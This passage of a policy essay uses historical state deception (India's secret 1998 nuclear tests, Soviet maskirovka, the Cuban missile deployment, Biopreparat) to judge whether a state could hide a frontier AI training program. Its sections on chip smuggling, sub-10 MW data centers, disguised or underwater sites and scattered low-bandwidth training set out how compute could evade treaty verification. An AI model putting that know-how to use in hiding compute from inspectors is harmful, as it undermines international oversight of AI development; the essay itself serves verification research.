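India also tried to keep spies and careless colleagues from revealing the decision to test. Scientists at the site wore army uniforms, which disguised them from observers on the ground and perhaps from satellites. Chand recalls that they could not get used to army boots and kept their sports shoes on, and that Abdul Kalam, the head of defence research, hid his famously long hair under a hat. Some scientists travelled under assumed names, and some went to other cities before continuing to Pokhran. Outlook India's *Omerta Code* describes a missile engineer who told his colleagues he was going to Delhi on holiday, despite the 40-degree heat.

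The team also took precautions against eavesdropping. DailyO reports that it used code words for the shafts in case the CIA was listening, calling one the "White House". One senior scientist told his wife not to call him because there were no phones where he was going.

The most important precaution against human sources was probably to tell very few people. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, even the defence minister did not know. A former head of India's atomic energy commission told Outlook India that about 20 people had known of the 1974 test in advance and that the number in 1998 could be smaller. The Irish Times' *250-strong scientific team toiled secretly on project for four years* seems to contradict this. Both figures could be right, because many of the specialists did not know what the others were doing, and someone could build a component for years without knowing when, or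 whether, India would use it.

The secrecy was imperfect. On 9 May Chand received an urgent order to set up secure communications near Pokhran, and he guessed from the location that it concerned nuclear tests. He had connected Pokhran with nuclear testing in 1985, when a friend let slip that he had won a medal for work there. A foreign agency with a few sources like Chand might also have guessed that tests were coming, though with only two days' notice.

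### A missile range and a policy review

India is also said to have drawn attention to the opposite side of the country. Geospatial World describes a build-up at Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast, before a test of a small surface-to-air missile. Defence researchers reportedly moved in more equipment than the test needed, including some that resembled the apparatus for a much larger ballistic missile. In Whaley's terms this would be decoying, again through satellite imagery. Jeremiah gave the story little credence when a reporter asked him about it. He may have been right, since it rests largely on unnamed Indian specialists who were celebrating a success.

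The evidence for diplomatic deception is much better. On 14 April, about a week after approving the tests, Vajpayee's government met Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations. According to Fair, Vajpayee told him not to worry, because India would conduct a strategic review and set up a national security council. The home minister assured Richardson that the BJP knew the difference between campaign rhetoric and governing. The State Department later counted 20 high-level contacts in which Indian officials said they had no immediate plans to test. American diplomats then passed on this false picture in their own reports.

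The review made a good cover story partly because it was real. Vajpayee had appointed a three-member task force on 10 April, and American observers knew that such reviews in India could take years. He misled them by letting them assume that the tests would wait for it. Jeremiah's review found evidence that not all of India's leaders knew about the tests, so some of the other officials may have believed what they were saying. Withholding the plans from its own ministers may have made India's diplomacy more convincing.

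India did very little to keep signs of its plans out of open sources, and anyone who took the following statements literally would have made a better forecast than the CIA did. The BJP's manifesto promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", meaning to add them to India's arsenal. On 2 April Pakistan's prime minister wrote to Clinton that he believed India was pressing ahead. A week before the tests, the Indian defence minister said publicly that the country should think about making nuclear weapons.

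### The Jeremiah review

Tenet gave Jeremiah ten days to find out what had gone wrong. The report is still secret, but Jeremiah described its main findings to reporters on 2 June 1998.

He found that agencies gave collection on the so-called rogue states priority over serious issues in other countries, such as India's nuclear program. Human sources were also weak. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Wake-up for the CIA* reported him as saying that the CIA effectively had no spies in India, but in public he described human intelligence as "seriously limited" around the world and avoided singling out India.

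The agencies also took far more pictures than their analysts could study. Best quotes Jeremiah as saying there was "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". Only one analyst regularly covered the Indian sites. Jeremiah assigned ten analysts and three support staff to re-examine the material for about five days, and they pieced together signs that something might have been going on. He warned that this was easier in retrospect, since similar activity had been visible at Pokhran for most of the decade.

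Jeremiah put the most weight on the mistaken assumption, shared by analysts and policymakers, that the BJP would behave as Americans would. They expected it to drop its campaign promises once in office, as politicians in Washington often do, and thought a sensible government would not sacrifice trade and aid for a test. He recommended bringing in outside experts and people who would argue for other readings of the evidence.

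Fair's interviews show how strong this assumption was. In 1999 one official still could not understand why India would "jeopardize all of this that we were promising". But Indian leaders saw waiting as the greater risk, because they expected the new treaty banning nuclear tests to make testing much harder after September 1999. Burr adds that analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory had doubted whether India's scientists were technically ready. On 13 April, a few days after Vajpayee's decision, the CIA produced a paper on the new government's prospects. Richelson notes that it hardly discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that a change of policy was not imminent.

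### Skill or inattention

Accounts differ on what the satellites saw. *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998) quotes an administration official who said the day after the first tests that "our overhead saw and heard nothing". But according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an analyst noticed suspicious activity about six hours before the explosions, around midnight in Washington, and was waiting for someone to review the finding. Burr also concludes that the imagery could have given early warning if anyone had analysed it in time. The later accounts are probably more accurate, since the first officials to speak had not yet had a chance to go back through the pictures.

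When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much of the outcome was American failure and how much was Indian success, he answered "about equal". Richelson also divided the credit in remarks reported by DNA India. It is hard to be more precise because by 1998 India had become better at hiding than in 1995, when satellites caught it, and the United States was also paying less attention.

Some evidence favors inattention as the explanation. The 1974 test had also surprised Washington, and the official inquiry blamed low priority and poor communication among agencies. Richelson finds the explanations for the two failures strikingly similar. The re-examination of the old pictures also suggests inattention, because India had apparently made the evidence ambiguous without removing it, and a larger or more suspicious team might have noticed it. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) argued that analysts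 should have foreseen both a higher chance of a test and an Indian effort to hide it. On that view, they should have been less reassured by an innocent-looking photograph than they were.

India may also have gained less from its secrecy than the story suggests. Jeremiah did not think Washington could have talked India out of testing this time even with a warning, and many of the officials Fair interviewed agreed. The Indians involved disagreed, and Chand was sure that one mistake would have brought back the foreign pressure of 1995 and stopped the tests again.

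### Which of these conditions an AI program would share

India had already prepared its test site. A state that already owned a large data center could similarly use it for a secret training run. If the center was always busy, it would look much the same from above during the run, as Pokhran did before the tests. A state that had to build the center first would also have to hide the construction, which is hard to conceal from satellites at that size.

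The visible work at Pokhran lasted only weeks, and a single training run can be about as short. But an AI program needs many runs and experiments over several years, and its operators would lose much of their computing time if they switched the chips off whenever a satellite passed. Working at night wouldn't help either, because a data center gives off heat around the clock.

Limiting the number of people who know about an AI program would be harder still. India could divide the work so that most of its specialists knew only their own part, and the physics was decades old. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people, many of whom change jobs, publish papers or talk to friends at rival companies. A government could perhaps restrict knowledge of one model to a small group, as India did with the date of its tests, but hiding that it had a serious program would be much harder.

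A state hiding an AI program could learn the collector's habits, since satellite orbits are still predictable, although there are many more satellites now. As in 1995, a government that confronts a rival with evidence of a hidden data center will show the rival what gave it away, but the government may have to do so anyway if it wants the rival to stop.

India's greatest advantage was that it needed secrecy only until the afternoon of 11 May. Vajpayee then announced the tests, because India wanted the world to know that it had nuclear weapons. A state might plan to reveal a powerful AI model in the same way, once it was too late for anyone to interfere. But if it wanted to use the model in secret, or to keep building better ones without provoking sabotage, it would have to hide the program indefinitely.

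## Hiding chips, data centers and power use

India lowered its nuclear devices into shafts that the army had prepared years earlier, but a frontier AI program needs hundreds of thousands of chips, buildings to hold them, cooling equipment, and as much electricity as a city. All of this leaves physical evidence, much of which lasts for years. How well a state could hide it depends mostly on the size of the program. A hundred H100 chips fit in a shipping container, while a hundred thousand draw at least 100 megawatts (MW).

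### Counting the chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so production is fairly easy to track. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, that three firms make the memory they need, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to the paper, a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. China has its own factories, but their output is small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, projects in *Geopolitics of AI* that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

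*How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch's data to count 20.2 million chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. The rest are 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China and 3.36 million that belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper's rough limit of a million chips for a hidden cluster assumes that investigators could trace most of these too.

It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. The same paper reports that Epoch had located the data centers that held only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch has since found many more, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in smaller or older sites that Epoch has not tried to catalogue.

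China is a real case of chips being hidden on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all AI compute in the country. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It then multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

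The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent. If all 300,000 were genuine, the total would be 375,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 3 million at 10 percent.

Epoch cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the gap of 50,000 as possible smuggling, though nobody has proved it. The American research group C4ADS (2026) traced diverted chips through six months of government records and trade data, and thinks its total is almost certainly too low. Fortune (2025) reports that American officials have hidden location trackers in the packaging of some server shipments under investigation.

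The smugglers seem to have kept most individual shipments secret, but not the scale of the trade. Grey-market sellers have to find customers, and journalists can pose as customers or interview the sellers. A state buying for one secret program might conceal its purchases better. Epoch notes that a scheme run entirely by the final user of the chips would be harder to observe.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about finding chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the group's proposal for an agreement under which the United States and China would jointly locate their chips. The group thinks they could find 98.5 percent. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5 percent of its stock would be about 30,000. Smugglers had probably brought in far more than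 that already, so the group's estimate depends on finding most of the smuggled chips in the buildings that house them.

### Watching a data center go up

Large data centers take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction begins, enough electricity for about a million American homes. The shortest time was a projection by Elon Musk's company xAI for its Colossus 2 site. A smaller site might take less time, but satellites would still have many chances to photograph it.

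Analysts can also see part of a data center's interior before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that an analyst can use the exposed foundations to estimate how many rows of equipment a hall will hold. It also compares photographs of a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder reported that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August.

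The analysts knew where to look in Ajman. The Federation considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers without other leads, and Epoch usually starts from a news story, a permit or a company statement. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite photographs of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

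Epoch's success is therefore weak evidence about how easily secret sites can be found, since they would have no public permits and might not resemble anything the owner had built before. Even ordinary Chinese sites are harder to count. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese AI computing capacity as a lower bound, partly because China publishes little about its infrastructure. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch, and spies who can supply the first clue, but they must search entire countries.

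### Power lines, generators and electricity records

An H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. Its transmission lines are visible from space. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar amounts of power and also have visible lines, so a state could try to pass off a data center as one of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that the authorities might check by sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. This is practical because there are few smelters, but the state has to let the inspectors in.

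Smaller sites are harder to single out by their power use because more facilities draw similar amounts. A data center draws a steady load day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 MW. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 MW. Electricity records can narrow the list of possible sites, but a rival would have to get them from the suspected state's utilities.

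A power meter on a known building could reveal much more. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. But a state is unlikely to let a rival attach a meter to a building whose existence it denies.

A state can also avoid the grid by generating its own power, but the generators may be visible. At its first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 in spring 2025, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Local opponents were free to arrange the flight, whereas a state can close its airspace. But the Federation thinks satellite pictures would also have been good enough to count the turbines.

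### Estimating capacity from the cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually on the roof or beside the building. Epoch estimates a site's computing capacity from this equipment.

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment in a satellite photograph. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones. The analyst then counts the units and measures the size of each unit and its fans. Epoch has a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that estimates from these measurements how much heat each unit can remove. Multiplying that estimate by the number of units gives the building's total cooling capacity.

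Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch divides the total by an overhead factor to get the power available to the computers. To estimate compute from that power, Epoch has to know or guess which chips are inside. It usually infers this from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and a permit for the building lists a water flow that corresponds to about 212 MW. Epoch assumes that a Google site's total power use is at most 1.2 times that of its computers, so the computers in that building could draw between 175 and 210 MW. For the entire site, Epoch's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW of computer power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

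Few estimates match the records as closely as this one. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be off by a factor of two, but where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch believes that 80 percent of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

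Estimating compute from power adds more uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's current figures, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of computer power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW but over a million H100-equivalents, because its chips do more computation per watt. Epoch knows roughly which chips Amazon and Oracle, the owner of the Abilene site, have bought. An analyst studying a secret site might have to guess which chips it uses, and this comparison suggests that the guess could change the compute estimate by more than half.

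Cooling equipment also shows only what a building could support. The owner might have filled it with dummy servers or might still be waiting for chips. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, even though each can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Amazon presumably wasn't trying to hide them, and Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

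### How small a site has to be

*How to Catch a GPU* examines how these traces fade as a site shrinks. The table gives its conclusions for four sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Satellites detect it reliably | Difficult to hide, but rivals could not rule it out |
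| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Rivals could not rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign | Little left to conceal |

Detectability drops most sharply just below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's, and at 100 the whole data center fits in a 12-metre container.

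The evidence for this threshold comes from one piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to recognise data centers in satellite photographs. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four sites are too few to show exactly where between 3.2 and 10 MW the classifier began to fail, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. On the other hand, undisguised sites are much easier to find than disguised ones. False alarms also matter. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a country with a million large buildings would produce a thousand suspects, and analysts would need some other way to check them.

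The threshold is a limit on power, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch expects Google's Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 on 395 MW of power for its computers, or about 2,300 per megawatt. A 10 MW site with equally efficient chips could hold roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. If satellites do not improve, the compute a state can keep below the threshold will probably double within a few years.

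### Underground, in disguise or under the sea

A state that wanted a larger hidden site would have to put it somewhere unusual or make it look like something else. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater data centers off Hainan.

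Seawater cools the chips cheaply and also hides their heat. The site would need 150 to 200 MW, which would take about 75 to 100 capsules. Teague and colleagues calculate that at a depth of about 35 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second would be enough to keep surface warming below 0.3 °C. Most coastal currents are faster than that, and natural variation would mask such a small change in temperature. An underwater microphone could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 km, which would usually mean entering the state's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also make a similar hum.

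Building the site would be much harder to hide. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables that a large site needs. Most carry transponders that broadcast their positions. The capsules would probably come from one of the few shipyards that can build submarine hulls, and satellites can watch those shipyards.

An underwater data center would also be hard to maintain. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers in Microsoft's underwater capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the capsule contained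 no GPUs, and nobody could repair a broken server until the capsule was raised. A state could install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending repair ships, but satellites would probably detect the ships.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data center on land. Technicians can walk into an underground site, and the state can disguise the digging as mining. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that large data centers are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and the heat does have to escape somewhere. Sensors can also detect vibrations from underground cooling machinery, but *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the sensors have to be near the site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

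Teague and colleagues think a disguised industrial building is the easiest option, because chips can arrive in ordinary deliveries and nobody is surprised to see workers at a factory. They accept that both kinds of land site, once running, may be easier to detect than an underwater one. Their detailed calculations cover only the underwater case, so the ranking is partly a judgement, but the evidence on construction and repairs supports it.

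### How long a hidden cluster would need

Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 100,000 hidden H100s would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^27 operations, many times larger than the biggest runs of 2024. With 10,000 chips, the run would take nearly eight years, by which time many of the chips would have failed or become obsolete. The same calculation gives the other times in the table.

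| Size of the run | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^25 operations | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10^26 operations | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^27 operations | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

These times may be twice as long as the real ones. Epoch believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, a less precise format in which an H100 works about twice as fast. At that speed, 100,000 chips would need about 146 days for the largest run in the table, and 10,000 would need four years.

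AI companies seldom publish the size of their largest runs, so their data centers offer the best comparison. Colossus 2, the largest by compute, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and could complete a run of 10^27 operations in 26 days on the assumptions in the table. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch separately projected that a single national project could reach 3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, which would take a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s about 240 years.

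A state with a hidden cluster would fall far behind rivals who could build in the open, but breaking a treaty would be much easier than keeping up with them. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, two would forbid training runs above 10^27 operations, one would set the limit at 10^25, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would set it at 10^24. Inspectors would have to find smaller sites to enforce a lower limit. A thousand hidden H100s could exceed the lowest one in about a month, and satellites would probably miss them.

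### Better algorithms and scattered sites

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Each tenfold improvement moves a state up one row in the table, so 10,000 chips can train a model in 290 days instead of eight years.

A state might gain by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms became three times as efficient every year. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s could start its training run of 10^27 operations now and finish in nearly eight years. If it waited two years, an equally capable model would need only a ninth of the operations. The run would then take less than 11 months, and the state would finish about three years from now.

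Better algorithms help a hidden project less in a race, because rivals with more chips can use them too. They matter more if an agreement has slowed the open programs. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate probably depends on how many new algorithms reach the hidden researchers, who could read anything the open programs published.

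A state could also divide its chips among many small sites. This is difficult with ordinary training methods, because the chips have to exchange results about once a second and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Researchers are developing low-bandwidth methods, in which sites exchange results less often. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that these methods will make compute limits harder to enforce, partly because they could let developers train on consumer graphics cards, which its count of 20.2 million AI chips excludes.

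With such methods, a state could replace one site of 100,000 H100s with a hundred sites of 1,000, each too small for satellites to recognise. It would still need 100,000 chips and 100 MW of power, and it would now need staff and deliveries at a hundred places. If rivals had a 2 percent chance of finding each site, independent of the others, they would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one.

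A program scattered across the country would also have to send results between its sites. Chips in a single data center exchange results over internal cables that outsiders can't easily tap, but a foreign intelligence service might notice regular traffic between sites even if it couldn't read the contents. After finding one site, it could try to follow the connections to the others.

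## How the Soviet Union and others hid whole weapons programs

A state that scattered its chips over a hundred sites would need a cover story for each one, and the stories could not contradict one another. The Soviet Union had long experience of coordinating deception on that scale. Its armed forces used deception in operations that took a few months to prepare, and its government kept the full extent of a biological weapons program secret for nearly two decades.

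### Maskirovka

Soviet officers called this work maskirovka. Glantz (1989), in *Soviet Military Deception in the Second World War*, explains that the term, often translated as "camouflage", covers everything from masking a soldier's foxhole to disinformation by the high command. In the official Soviet definition, its purpose is to mislead an enemy about the location and condition of forces and their commanders' plans. The high command was responsible for deception in whole campaigns. Commanders of armies and of fronts (groups of armies) handled single operations, and divisions and smaller units hid their own preparations for battle.

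A 1924 Soviet directive listed four forms of maskirovka: concealment, imitation, demonstrations and disinformation. *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie 1985) describes how the Soviets used all four before their counteroffensive at Stalingrad in November 1942. Camouflage companies concealed an ammunition depot by disguising it as a farming village. Engineers put up 22 bridges over the Don, five of them imitations meant to draw German fire. As a demonstration, armies north of the city dug fortifications to draw attention away from the sector of the main attack. Army newspapers spread disinformation by printing articles about defence.

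The directive also set out four principles. Activity means trying to steer the enemy's decisions instead of merely hiding from him. Naturalness, or plausibility, means the false picture has to look right, and Beaumont (1982), in *Maskirovka*, adds that it had to fit both Soviet doctrine and what the enemy could reasonably expect. Variety keeps the enemy from recognising a trick he has seen before. Continuity means leaving no gaps, because one careless day can expose the whole scheme. To deceive German pilots, the Soviet air force sometimes made a working airfield look like one of its many dummy airfields by camouflaging it badly on purpose and covering the real aircraft in cloth of an unnatural colour.

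By the mid-1930s, Red Army regulations required every operational plan to include a maskirovka plan, according to *A Deception Primer for the Fledgling Red Army* (Glantz, 2016). The commander decided on the deception and the attack at the same time, and his staff then planned them together. *Soviet Operational Deception* (Armstrong, 1989) describes what the staff had to specify, including who would carry out each measure, when, and with what resources. When the 65th Army crossed the Dnieper in October 1943, its plan assigned smoke screens to 13 sectors along 30 km of river. Some of the smoke covered places where nobody was crossing, and a German division attacked there.

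The Soviets took years to become good at military deception. Germany surprised them completely in June 1941, and for more than a year afterwards they rarely managed anything beyond camouflage. Even in 1943 results were uneven. Armstrong blames staffs that left out some branches, particularly the engineers. He also blames careless use of radio, which repeatedly gave deceptions away.

### Operation Bagration

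In spring 1944 the Soviet General Staff planned its main summer offensive, Operation Bagration, against the German Army Group Center in Belorussia. On 3 May it ordered two fronts, one well to the north and the other well to the south, to fake preparations for their own attacks. The southern front had to simulate eight or nine divisions. Undefended dummy tanks would have looked suspicious, so the order required real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols to protect them. The front also had to photograph its display from the air to check that it looked convincing.

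Meanwhile seven armies moved into position behind the fronts that would attack. They marched at night without using their radios, and had no contact with civilians. Their pilots could not fly reconnaissance over German territory. Anti-aircraft units were forbidden to fire together at a lone German reconnaissance plane, presumably because this would have shown how many guns had arrived. When one tank army left Ukraine, the front it was leaving set up 17 false fuel dumps, broadcast engine noise and imitated the army's radio traffic from a script that included some messages in deliberately weak code. This part of the deception did not fully work, apparently because German agents reported the dummies.

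Some of the most useful misdirection used real forces. Before Bagration began, three tank armies gathered opposite Lvov, south of Belorussia, and drew German attention. They were also meant to attack there as the next stage of the summer campaign.

In early May the German army's eastern intelligence staff predicted offensives toward the Baltic and, more probably, the Balkans, with relative quiet in front of Army Group Center. On 20 May Hitler moved the group's only mobile reserve, a panzer corps, to the south. Over the next two weeks or so, three of the group's armies detected preparations for an attack and correctly identified most of the places where it would come. But on 2 June the intelligence staff dismissed this activity as an apparent deception. The offensive began three weeks later and destroyed about 25 divisions, some 350,000 men.

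The Soviet offensive Operation Bagration succeeded even though the Germans nearest to the attack saw it coming. The Soviets only had to keep the German high command expecting a different attack. This was easier because the Germans had underestimated Soviet manpower and industry for years and did not think the Soviets could be so strong in several places at once. An analyst who notices something odd about a data center may also be dismissed if superiors have already decided that the rival's real effort is elsewhere.

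Two months later the Soviets began a deception that needed almost no equipment. Through a captured German lieutenant colonel, they persuaded the German high command that 2,500 of its soldiers were trying to fight their way home from behind Soviet lines. The Germans dropped supplies, agents and radio operators to this fictitious force until April 1945. Beaumont notes that the Germans repeatedly tried to verify that the force existed but always fell just short of certainty.

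### Missiles for Cuba

In spring 1962 Nikita Khrushchev decided to place nuclear missiles in Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes how the General Staff began planning with only five officers. A colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal so that no typist would see it. Couriers carried every message about the deployment by hand, because the planners would not risk even coded communications.

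Soviet planners also deceived their own side. They called the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far northeast of the Soviet Union, told the troops they were going somewhere cold, and issued many of them skis and felt boots. Ships' captains learned their destination from an envelope opened in the Atlantic. Tractors and harvesters stood on deck while the soldiers stayed below, in temperatures that reached 49 °C, and came up only at night for a few minutes at a time. By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, four times as many as American intelligence believed.

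The secrecy was far from perfect. By late August American analysts knew of 57 voyages in little more than a month, and intercepted signals showed that Soviet ships were falsely declaring their ports and cargo. Some experts speculated that one freighter, the *Poltava*, was carrying ballistic missiles, since it had the large hatches they required.

The Soviets and Cubans tried to discredit information they could not hide. According to a former Cuban intelligence officer, they leaked accurate details of the deployment through Miami exile groups that the CIA did not trust. Cuban intelligence had also intercepted some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, and in late September it let them through. By then the CIA had heard so many wild stories from Cuba, including some about Chinese and African troops, that it paid no attention. Hansen cautions that this officer's account was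 the only one of its kind. If it is accurate, Cuba deliberately led its enemy to dismiss true information, as Cao Cao's enemy had done by chance when he took a genuine message for a trick.

Soviet diplomats lied about the missiles. On 4 September the ambassador in Washington assured Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, that there would be no surface-to-surface missiles in Cuba, but the first ones arrived four days later.

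The launch sites exposed the operation because each had concrete slabs, fuel trucks, several buildings and hundreds of metres of thick cable, with no fence and few trees to hide any of it. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane flew over the San Cristóbal area for six minutes and took 928 photographs. Soviet crews covered the missiles with nets and tarpaulins only after President Kennedy announced the discovery.

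Soviet planners could have foreseen that the missiles would be spotted in Cuba. Sharaf Rashidov, the politician whose delegation of agricultural experts provided cover for the first military envoys, had claimed that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Anatoli Gribkov, a general on the planning staff, thought only someone inexperienced in military matters could believe this, but nobody seems to have overruled the optimists. Khrushchev had intended to announce the deployment himself on a visit to Cuba in November, but it was discovered about a month earlier, and he had to remove the missiles. Smuggled chips have a similar weakness, because even if they can be hidden in a ship, they still have to be put in a building with power and cooling.

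### Biopreparat

Some Soviet secrets lasted much longer. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union began building deep underground command posts for its leaders to use in a nuclear war. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) reports that two of them near Moscow looked like research and development sites from above. A US Air Force group worked out their real purpose in the early 1980s by looking for anomalies and changes in ten years of photographs.

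The biological weapons program also used research as its cover, on a far larger scale. President Nixon ended the American program in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that at about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build up a large program based on new biotechnologies such as genetic engineering. The Soviet Union then joined the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons. It violated the treaty for more than fifteen years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

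*Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Soviet Ministry of Defence ran five military laboratories. Nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

This cover was unusually strong because the visible work was almost the same as the hidden work. A laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax bacteria, and the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Germany's Advertising Squadrons needed a cover story to explain military pilots, while Biopreparat only had to hide what its plants were for. Nobody could tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant in a satellite photograph, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors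 to go inside. It is similarly hard to tell from the outside what a data center is used for.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in southern Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. A military microbiology laboratory called Compound 19 stood nearby. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, American officials alleged that the bacteria had escaped from a military plant that was mass-producing them.

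The meat story was plausible because anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals and had been present among livestock in the region since before 1917. Sheep and cattle south of the city had in fact died of it that spring. Newspapers and posters warned people about uninspected meat, and officials burned such meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. In 1980 Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published articles that supported the official account. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

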